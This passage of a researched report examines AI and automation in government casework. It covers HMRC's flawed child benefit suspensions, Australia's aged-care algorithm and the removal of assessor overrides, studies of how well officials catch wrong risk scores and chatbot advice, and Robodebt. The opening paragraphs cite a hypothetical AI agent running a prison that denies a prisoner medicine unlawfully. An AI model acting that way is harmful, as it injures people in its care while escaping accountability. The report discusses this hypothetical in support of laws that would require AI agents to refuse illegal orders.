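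O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" is a safeguard against elected leaders who want to become dictators, because such leaders need the army, the police and the bureaucracy to go along with them. They also imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden even where the state is immune. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, and fear of personal punishment would not restrain the agent.

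O'Keefe and colleagues do not conclude that people must keep these jobs. They want the law to require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, and to bar agents that don't from certain government roles. They are sceptical of a general ban, partly because citizens would lose the benefits of AI and partly because governments may need AI to oversee other AI systems.

This argument adds little to the case for keeping caseworkers in a single permit office. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people being replaced across the state, the economy and culture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument matters more for police, prisons and fraud investigations, where an unlawful instruction can do serious harm. Discretion can also undermine lawful orders, as it did in Boston.

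### AI assistants in use now

Governor Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania added AI to existing work by training 175 state employees to use ChatGPT responsibly, according to *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (McCue, 2026). The state reported that they saved an average of 95 minutes when they used it to draft documents and summarise long ones.

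That figure comes from the government that ran the programme, and it measures time saved, not the quality of the documents. The public benefit also depends on how employees use that time. In a benefits office, 95 minutes would be enough for nine ten-minute calls about odd figures. But an agency may use the savings to manage with fewer people. Will describes the US Agriculture Department as trying to "get smarter" about AI with fewer resources.

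The US Department of Health and Human Services is testing AI in processing freedom of information requests, which people use to ask for government records. Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, reports that the department wants a more efficient and responsive programme. Response times are easy to measure, but wrongly withheld text is harder to detect because requesters cannot see what is under a redaction. Experienced employees who recognise overcautious redactions can therefore be a useful informal check.

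Other projects involve decisions about individuals more directly. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) covers the use of AI on unemployment claims, court cases, prescriptions and permits. Any report of minutes saved on this work would also need to include an error rate.

### Faster versions of a bad process

Critics of adding AI to an existing process object that it preserves the process's faults and lets staff make the same errors faster. If an agency's income records are out of date, for example, staff who use an AI assistant to draft decisions from them will send out wrong decisions sooner.

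The earlier example of a faulty rule shows how this can hurt people. If caseworkers report the fault in 1 percent of cases, the first report comes after 100 cases on average, however fast the office works. But if correcting the rule then takes two months and the office handles 500 affected cases a month, another 1,000 people will receive a wrong decision in the meantime, or 2,000 if AI has doubled the office's speed. Hurried caseworkers may also notice less. If they report the fault in only 0.1 percent of cases, the chance that nobody reports it in 500 cases rises from 0.7 percent to 61 percent.

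Defenders of retrofit can answer that an agency doesn't have to replace a whole process to fix a known fault. In the earlier building permit example, the agency could take the missing documents from its own registers and still have an officer read the plans, phone about anything odd, and decide every case.

An existing process also gives an agency something to compare the AI system against. Landau thought governments should try competing approaches side by side, because every new plan is an experiment and needs a control. An agency could have caseworkers and the AI system decide the same 1,000 cases separately, then investigate every disagreement. Some would reveal informal checks that aren't in any manual. An agency that favours greenfield design could run the same test, but only while it still has its caseworkers.

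Adding AI to an existing process is harder to defend when the whole process is at fault. A better tool for caseworkers does nothing for people who never apply, and it helps little where several decisions have to change together. Repeated additions can also make a system impossible to understand, as happened with the Dutch child benefit software.

Adding AI to an existing process may not even keep officials in it for long. The Dutch student grants agency automated its work piece by piece and still ended up with no official involved in routine cases. Officials stopped phoning the dean without anyone having to decide that they should.

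## The case that law and incentives matter more than the design

Officials also stopped handling routine Dutch traffic fines, although the government built that system in one go. One explanation is a third view, that the choice of design matters little and the outcome depends on whether the rule is lawful, who has to prove a mistake, how much money the project is supposed to save, and whether appeals lead the agency to fix the cause of an error. Checks cost the agency money but mostly benefit claimants, so an agency under pressure will cut them however it designed the process.

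### Appeals, proof and promised savings

A better workflow does little good if the rule it applies is unlawful, as in Robodebt, or harsh, like the Dutch rule on repaying childcare benefits. Administrative lawyers therefore look first at the rule and at what happens when someone challenges it.

The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that hearings and appeals cannot by themselves make decisions on large numbers of benefit claims accurate, fair and timely. Many people who receive a wrong decision never appeal, and a ruling on one file may not change how the office handles the next. Mashaw thought fairness required agencies to control the quality of all their decisions, including those that nobody contests.

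In the earlier benefits office example, appeals alone left 1,400 of 2,000 errors uncorrected. If all 2,000 came from 20 faulty rules, each affecting 100 people, and 30 percent appealed successfully, somebody would almost certainly win a case against every rule. An agency that then corrected the rules and reopened the other cases would fix nearly all the errors, whereas 560 remained in the earlier example even with caseworkers in place. But if half the errors were one-off mistakes, such as a mistyped income, about 700 would remain.

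In *The New Digital Future for Welfare* (2018), Terry Carney, an Australian scholar of social security law, argued that Robodebt was unlawful because it left people to disprove debts that the agency was legally required to prove. The burden of proof also determines what happens when someone doesn't reply. Suppose an agency queries 100 people, 60 of whom are entitled to their benefit, and 15 of those 60 never answer because they have moved or lost the documents. If claimants have to prove their entitlement, those 15 wrongly lose their benefit, and the agency may count them as successful checks.

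Promised savings can make this worse. Once a government has put a project's savings in its budget, an official who wants to keep a slow check has to explain the shortfall. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the UK Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised a supposed £45 billion annual saving from digitisation and warned that such projections encourage the belief that "over-optimism, rather than achievement and honesty, will be rewarded".

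### Britain's child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents usually don't have to reconfirm their claim until the child turns 16, so someone who moves abroad without telling HMRC may receive payments for years. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes an attempt to use travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find these people. This was a retrofit, because HMRC added these records to its existing method of investigating claims. The decisions to suspend payments were made by staff rather than software.

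The travel records were weak evidence of where someone lived. They came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before a flight, so a person who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. HMRC used only flight data, so a family that flew out and returned by ferry could also look absent. The Home Office had warned that the data alone could not establish residence. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll records for signs of a current UK job before opening an enquiry.

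HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. It had planned to use experienced staff from the tax credits system, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. It considered the check too complicated for them, because interpreting gaps in pay, occupational pensions and foreign employers takes judgement. Staff made the change at a workshop, and no senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole. Staff also introduced a 14-page form with more than 70 questions for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, who HMRC believes were the majority.

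By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One of them, a Tesco supermarket worker, said he was "absolutely raging at having to prove that I live in my own country", according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. He pointed out that his payroll records would have shown that he lived there.

HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that by late July 2026 the agency had confirmed about 14,400 of these claimants as eligible and found 9,300, or 39 percent, ineligible. HMRC had therefore wrongly flagged about three in five. In Northern Ireland, where people can fly out from Belfast and return overland from Dublin, it had wrongly flagged 744 of 826. The totals are not exact, because HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents,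 so some ineligible claimants may have been confirmed as eligible. It also ended payments to people who never replied, some of whom may have been eligible.

The National Audit Office's figures from April 2026 allow a comparison with the pilot:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches investigated** | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| **Cleared by the payroll check** | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
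| **Found eligible in other ways, after suspension** | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| **Found ineligible** | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| **Still open** | 0 | 628 |

If HMRC had done the payroll check first, it could have spared about 5,300 claimants from suspension. But about 8,800 eligible claimants would still have temporarily lost their payments, because HMRC suspended people before asking them anything. Even in the pilot, which used experienced staff and included the check, HMRC wrongly suspended 1,411 of 3,656 claimants. HMRC took the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims as a reason to keep suspending payments immediately.

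Asking first would have cost little. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for an extra month, at about £27 a week for one child, would have cost £1.1 million, or £1.8 million if each had two children. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million.

Incentives may help explain why HMRC didn't wait for its experienced staff. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims. At the pilot's success rate, that would take about 33,600 enquiries, nine times as many as in the pilot, which 15 investigators had run, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. A delay would have reduced savings the government had already announced. However, the auditors attribute the change to staffing and weak oversight, so the savings target's influence is plausible but unproven.

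HMRC also had little reason to notice the harm. It tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented, but had no targets for how it treated claimants. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 22 pence for each eligible claimant it had suspended. The larger cost to HMRC was the staff time spent handling more than 22,500 calls.

Those calls, together with press reports and questions from members of Parliament, alerted HMRC to the problem by mid-October. Complaints about child benefit as a whole had not risen. HMRC then opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly number, before stopping at the end of the month. Formal appeals did little to expose the problem because people can appeal only after a final decision.

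Legal approval did not prevent the problem either. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but it did not oversee how HMRC ran its enquiries, and HMRC had no duty to tell the board about changes made after the pilot.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check at the beginning, and claimants now get at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 cases and found almost half ineligible. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period, with safeguards. The first rollout accidentally searched five years of records instead of one, which made some errors more likely.

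### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool is closer to greenfield design, although it keeps the interview with a human assessor. The assessor records an older person's needs, using up to 11 clinical tests. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels for ongoing support at home. The government calls this process rule-based, not AI, according to the trade publication HelloCare (2025). A separate algorithm determines how urgent the case is.

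In May 2025, official guidance still let assessors adjust the results, but that changed when a new aged care law took effect in November. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include a message telling assessors not to use the override function to change someone's level of home support, for example from 3 to 4. They could still use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes. An official formally makes each classification decision but must follow the method set out in the rules.

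An assessor may see that a woman with dementia needs more help than her funding level provides, but the law does not let the assessor raise it. A lawful rule can therefore remove an informal check as effectively as an unlawful one, and is harder to challenge in court.

The department had limited evidence for removing this power. It built the algorithm on data from about 22,000 trial assessments in 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data, said it was prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the system worked well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Assessors had used some tests, including a depression scale, in fewer than 3 percent of the trial assessments, probably because few people met the criteria. Fewer than 660 people therefore provided data on how those results relate to the support someone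 needs.

The government may have removed the override partly to save money. A Senate inquiry heard that it decided to do so in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. A commentary in Aged Care Insite suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would. The timing doesn't prove the motive, and the commentary doesn't measure any shortfall.

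The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. The argument is serious because a generous assessor in one town can use up money that someone in another town needs more. But assessors could still be allowed to depart from the result if they give written reasons, with audits to check whether some do so much more often than others.

Ministers have gradually given ground:

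- In February 2026, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as reported in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026).
- By early July, the Senate had passed a bill to restore the override despite the government's opposition, and Rae had promised some form of human oversight, according to Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.
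- The department later introduced a function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment, which critics call a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.
- In August, the Senate backed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026).

The Senate's bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believe the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These corrections would mostly raise spending or move one person ahead of another, so a government with a fixed budget has a reason to resist them.

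An assessor could use the editing function to correct a wrong entry, but it doesn't help when the algorithm gives correct answers too little weight. The assessor might then be tempted to change the answers until the level looks right, as Ontario's caseworkers did, and the department would collect misleading data about people's needs.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers produce a result, which makes it hard for an applicant to show where the mistake lies. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the official inquiry into Robodebt, one on transparency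 and review and the other on independent auditing of automated decisions.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and has announced an independent review of the algorithms. In late November, a Senate committee also called for legislation to allow overrides, Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

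Nobody has established how often the tool is wrong, and the Ombudsman did not test its clinical accuracy. The industry body Ageing Australia has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. Both figures suggest a real problem, but neither gives an error rate, because people with a good result have no reason to report it.

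### How design can protect a check

Supporters of greenfield design can reply that HMRC's payroll check was easy to cut because it depended on scarce staff. HMRC held both the benefit claims and the payroll records, and its new staff learned a simplified version of the check within weeks. Software could probably have run a similar check on every match before HMRC contacted anyone, and HMRC would then have had no need to cut it when staff were short. Software would have been less useful for self-employed people, who don't appear in the payroll records, or for company directors, whose pay is weaker evidence of where they live.

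But designing a workflow around AI from the start can also make a check easy to remove. Every Australian assessor uses the same tool under the same rules, so the government could at once take away every assessor's power to correct home support levels. In an office where caseworkers phone employers on their own initiative, a manager would have to find out about the calls before stopping them.

Defenders of retrofit can point to HMRC's recovery. It knew from the pilot how to do the payroll check, and it had people who could answer the phone and reinstate payments. It made its main corrections within two to four weeks of noticing the problem. In Australia, assessors still meet applicants and see their results, so they could publicly dispute the minister's assurances, and a fully automated system would have had fewer people able to do that.

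Keeping people in the process prevented neither problem. HMRC's staff suspended thousands of eligible claimants by hand, and Australia's assessors could see that a level was wrong but could not change it. An official needs time, information and legal authority to correct a mistake, and a budget or a statute can take away any of these.

The third view also has a weakness, because law and design overlap. HMRC's choice to suspend a payment before or after asking for evidence is both a rule about who bears the risk of a mistake and a step in the workflow. Someone who counts every such step as law will always find that law matters more. A fairer test would change the rule and the workflow separately and compare the results. HMRC's relaunch changed both at once, so the lower share of eligible people among its closed cases cannot show how much each change helped. HMRC could have separated the effects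 by giving some claimants a month's notice without first checking their payroll records, but it would then have sent worrying letters to people it could easily have cleared.

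## How often officials catch errors

HMRC's payroll check and Australia's override protect people only if officials notice mistakes. Supporters of retrofit assume that they often do, while many advocates of greenfield design doubt it. The earlier benefits-office example used assumed catch rates of 60 percent, or 20 percent when caseworkers were hurried. Studies of real staff suggest that no single rate applies everywhere. On one child-welfare hotline, scores that were far too low made almost no difference to how staff treated high-risk families. In a test of benefits advisers, a wrong suggestion from a chatbot halved the share of right answers.

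### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk model's score for each family, from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk families, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model wrong data, often zeros in place of real entries, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked how staff had responded. The data covered 11,802 reports and excluded those the law required the county to investigate.

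Staff used more than the displayed score to decide which families to investigate. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The results of the visits mostly supported these choices, as social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low and to 15 percent of the others. Families who should have had the highest-risk label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

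Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with an inflated score about as often as families who really had that score. At the top, they investigated 66 percent of all families the tool flagged and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake, though some of the wrongly flagged families probably needed investigating anyway. The difficulty of spotting inflated scores is worrying for benefit agencies, because a false fraud alert is also a score that is too high.

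Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the fault was a fairly mild test of whether officials catch errors. The study also counts a score as wrong if it differs from the one the model should have shown, but that score may itself have been a poor guide to the child's safety. Recalculated scores sometimes reflected later information, such as a change in which adult was the suspected abuser, although the researchers expected this to matter less than the fault.

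Staff could resist the wrong scores because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history in the original records, which the fault had not affected. The tool gave no explanation for its scores, and the researchers suspect that an explanation might have discouraged staff from opening the records themselves. De-Arteaga and her co-authors also point out that staff had learned the job before the score existed. It is unclear whether people hired after the score was introduced would do as well, and Bainbridge's account of plant operators gives a reason to doubt it.

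### A trial with and without the score

The hotline study looked back at decisions staff had already made. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar risk model in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five child-protection workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see the model's score, from 1 to 20. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

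The teams investigated about the same share of families with or without the score, but chose different families. Children in households with a visible score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. On a broader index of hospital visits that can indicate maltreatment, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children the county placed in foster care during the trial and other children. The result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and hospital records are an indirect measure of abuse.

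The workers had an advantage over the model because they knew what was in the new report. The model used several hundred facts about the family's past, but it did not have access to the allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse might get a low score, although state law required an investigation. A family with a long history might get a high score even when the new report did not describe abuse. The score saved the team some searching through old records. The team's notes suggest that it then talked more about who lived in the household and what had changed, and the gains were largest in complicated cases.

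Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the model would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the model decide was neither legal nor practical. Still, the trial is good evidence that a retrofit can improve decisions when the model and the official have different information.

### Errors that officials add

An official who corrects some errors may introduce others. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 44 percent of US food stamp denials are incorrect and that 20 to 40 percent of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system contain errors. It also describes a "benefits roulette", in which the result may depend more on who handles a claim than on its facts.

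Los Angeles offers a detailed example of what hurried officials miss. When someone whom a debt collector sues does not respond, the court can order payment without a hearing. Court attorneys first check the collector's papers against more than a dozen legal requirements, in about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had approved:

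- 4 percent had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over
- 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount
- 32 percent had errors that the collector should have had to fix first

Only 6 percent of people sued by debt collectors in that court respond, so for most of them the attorney's check is the only one. The audit does not give a catch rate because it left out the cases the attorneys stopped.

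Some errors also fall more heavily on one group. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk factors. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so this finding is tentative.

In Allegheny County, the tool seems to have been the more uneven of the two. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared what staff did with what would have happened if the score alone had decided:

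| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff before the tool** | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| **Staff with the tool** | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| **Tool alone (estimate)** | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The researchers conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity. But the racial gap in staff decisions was almost the same before the tool arrived, so staff may have mostly kept their old pattern. The estimate for the tool alone assumes that 58 percent of all children would be investigated, well above the share that staff investigated, which may account for part of the tool's larger gap. A gap between groups also does not show which children needed a visit.

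The same team first reported that the tool alone would have been more accurate than staff, at 51.0 percent against 46.5. The county then sent better data, because one identification number in the old files could refer to several children. On the new data, staff scored slightly higher, at 50.4 percent against 48.4 for the tool, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

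Officials can also show selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They trusted an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so the experiments found no automation bias. But whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

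De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that judges in real bail cases in Kentucky overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Selective adherence can make an average catch rate misleading. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and caseworkers clear 80 in the first group and 40 in the second. They catch 60 percent of the errors overall, but they leave 20 innocent people under suspicion in the first group and 60 in the second, a disparity that the software alone would not have produced.

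### Wrong suggestions from language models

The child-welfare tools were risk models that produced a number. Officials may find a language model's output harder to doubt, because it can be a fluent written answer to the exact question they are working on.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this with 125 advisers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The advisers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. The researchers controlled how often the suggestions were wrong.

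| Chatbot's accuracy | Advisers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| **No chatbot** | 49% |
| **53 to 73%** | 57% |
| **80 to 93%** | 73% |
| **96 to 100%** | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped advisers on average, but its wrong suggestions made them less accurate. On 35 questions that language models had answered wrongly, advisers without a chatbot got 38 percent right. With a correct suggestion they got 73 percent right, and with a wrong one only 19 percent, which is close to the 20 percent assumed for hurried caseworkers.

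The advisers did not know most of these answers themselves, so it is fairer to compare their results with how they would have done alone. Wrong suggestions cut the number of right answers they gave by about half.

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions. Advisers alone got about 75 percent of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 85 percent, while a wrong one cut it by about two-thirds, to roughly 25 percent. If a chatbot is right a fraction *a* of the time, advisers using it get 85*a* + 25(1 − *a*) percent of easy questions right. That is more than 75 percent only if the chatbot is right at least 83 percent of the time. Across all 35 questions, the chatbot has to be right only a little over a third of the time to improve advisers' accuracy.

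Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the 83 percent is a rough estimate. Even so, an agency should probably set a higher standard for suggestions on routine questions, because staff are more likely to know the answers already and a wrong suggestion could mislead them. The real chatbot that inspired the study scored 85 percent on the multiple-choice questions and 76 percent on a sample that asked for a written answer.

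Advisers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. They therefore ignored a lot of good advice too. On hard questions, advisers with a perfect chatbot still got only 65 percent right. The suggestions did not save time either. Advisers took a median of 37 seconds per question with them and 38 seconds without.

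The test probably made errors harder to catch than they would be in real use, because the researchers asked advisers not to look anything up and the suggestions had no citations. Nava, which built the real chatbot and employs one of the study's authors, describes a tool that links its answers to approved sources. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, advisers also used the chatbot in a 14-week pilot, but usage tended to decline.

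Citations may have helped in a second experiment by Worledge and colleagues, which tested an assistant that checks debt cases against the legal requirements and highlights the passages it relied on. In a trial with 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0 percent more accurate and 25.9 percent faster on average across requirements. On requirements that involved a lot of searching, the assistant cut errors by up to 62 percent. The students had more time than court staff, and the averages do not show how well they did when the assistant was wrong.

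The way a tool presents its answer can greatly affect how well people do when the answer is wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose which legal provision a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with an "evaluative" display, meant to help users weigh the possible answers themselves, than with a conventional explanation. People also did much better when the AI's answer was completely off the subject than when it was a near miss. Benefit officials may face mostly near misses, because a language model that misreads a rule will usually cite a real rule from the right programme.

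Magesh and colleagues built a tool for the adjudicators who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. It suggests topics to follow up, then drafts questions for the worker and the former employer, and the adjudicator can edit these questions. In a trial, adjudicators used the tool on real past cases, and the agency's quality reviewers graded the results.

Adjudicators rated the tool highly, and their questions were much better than those in the agency's past files. But adjudicators who worked without it in the same trial did just as well and worked just as fast. This implies that their work was also better than that in the past files, perhaps because they had more time or knew that someone would grade them. An agency that had compared the tool only with its old records would have attributed the improvement to AI. The tool may still have made adjudicators more consistent with one another.

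*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), which uses Colorado's training materials for the same job, describes a different kind of mistake, in which AI systems tend to presume facts that are missing from a file. Agencies train adjudicators to recognise when a file lacks the facts for a decision. Suppose a worker writes that she quit because the warehouse was unsafe, but not whether she complained to her manager first. A trained adjudicator would ask, but an official who receives a finished draft has to notice that nobody did, which is probably harder than spotting a wrong date.

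### Laws that depend on human review

Many laws nonetheless rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents, including 23 laws or bills, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. EU data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system.

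Green argues that most research finds people unable to do the job these policies give them. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm look safe and let the agency and its supplier blame the junior official who approved the result.

The Allegheny and Colorado studies show that people can sometimes catch errors, but both involved trained staff with information of their own. Green's proposal would allow for such cases. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of human review works, give the public a chance to review that evidence, and win approval. This is a better test than whether a human is present, but it would need to be repeated whenever working conditions change, as they did between HMRC's pilot and its rollout.

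*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that the person overseeing a system remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness is unlikely to be enough, because an adviser in Los Angeles could know that chatbots make mistakes and still not know which of the 45 suggestions were wrong.

Some officials may not know what their own rules require. A multi-country survey, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), found that frontline public workers use generative AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules for it. Much of this use began with individual workers rather than their employers. An agency that doesn't know its staff are using a tool can hardly test how well they catch its errors.

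### What officials need in order to catch errors

Allegheny's hotline staff differed most clearly from the Los Angeles advisers in having independent information. An AI assistant can deprive officials of that information without changing their jobs. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers working with a large Canadian child-welfare agency found that language models could trace themes through a family's file but could not reliably pick out the notes relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A caseworker who reads only the notes the AI selects will therefore miss the most information about the families with the most complex cases. Citations don't reveal these omissions, because they only help officials check what the AI included against the file.

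Officials also need time. The average debt case in Los Angeles runs to about 55 pages, so a four-minute review allows a little over four seconds per page. The research assistants who did the audit averaged 14 minutes. Spending ten more minutes on each of the court's roughly 30,000 annual requests would take about 5,000 hours a year, the work of about three full-time attorneys. An AI assistant could free up some of that time, but rising expectations may absorb such gains, according to the multi-country survey.

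Officials need the authority to depart from the output, and that authority should not be too hard to use. Colorado's teams could ignore the score. In Allegheny County, staff had to ask a supervisor before ignoring the highest scores, but not before ignoring low ones. They investigated 71 percent of families with the highest-risk label, up from 58 percent of the families who would have had that label before the tool was introduced. The approval rule may be one reason they corrected high scores less than low ones. They may also have feared missing a case of abuse more than making an unnecessary visit. An agency that wants its officials to catch false fraud alerts should make it at least as easy to dismiss an alert as to pursue one.

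Feedback is the least tested condition. The Los Angeles advisers did not adjust how often they followed the chatbot to match its quality, even after dozens of questions. People may not learn much from ordinary casework either. If a Colorado team decides not to investigate, the family often never hears from the county, and the team may learn of a mistake only if someone reports the family again.

US unemployment agencies already audit a random sample of decisions every quarter. An agency could also give officials test files in which it knows the AI's recommendation is wrong, then tell them which ones they missed. The results would also show how often the agency's own officials catch errors. With 200 test files, the agency could estimate a catch rate near 60 percent to within about seven percentage points.

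## Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system, where the officer was removed

An agency can test how well its officials catch errors only while officials still see the cases. In the mid-2010s, Australia and Michigan automated much of the work of finding people who seemed to have been overpaid benefits. Australia's scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, was a retrofit that changed an existing way of comparing benefit records with tax records. Michigan's was closer to greenfield design, since it replaced the state's old unemployment software with a new platform, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Both systems used rule-based automation rather than modern AI, and both handled people's wages wrongly in nearly the same way.

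### Who did the work before and after Robodebt

In Australia, the Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law behind them. For years, Human Services had compared the income recipients declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. It treated a mismatch as a reason to look at the file, not as proof of a debt.

The most detailed account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of its overview, which describes how the work changed:

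| Task | Before Robodebt | Robodebt's online system, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing cases** | Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment | Software sent about 20,000 letters a week |
| **Reading the file** | An officer looked for an explanation | Usually nobody |
| **Asking the recipient** | An officer made contact and could settle a simple mismatch | A letter told the recipient to go online |
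| **Getting pay records** | An officer required the employer to supply them | The recipient had to find them |
| **If the recipient didn't reply** | The officer could still get the records from the employer | Software estimated the income and raised a debt |

The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* confirms that officers used to ask employers for income data with dates, which show whether someone earned the money while on benefit or afterwards.

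The government's first plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. Officers reviewing 20,000 a year would have needed 43 years to finish. The promised savings therefore depended on involving almost no staff. Human Services deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of its letters, and managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

The work became harder when it passed from officers to recipients. An officer could use legal powers to demand records from an employer, but a recipient had to ask a former boss, who might have gone out of business or not known that the person had been on benefits. Some of the pay was five years old, although the department had said on its website that people needed to keep payslips for only six months.

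The designers also overestimated what the remaining files were worth. Officers had already reviewed the most promising 20,000 or so from each year, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held only a total for each job. Robodebt used income averaging, dividing that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

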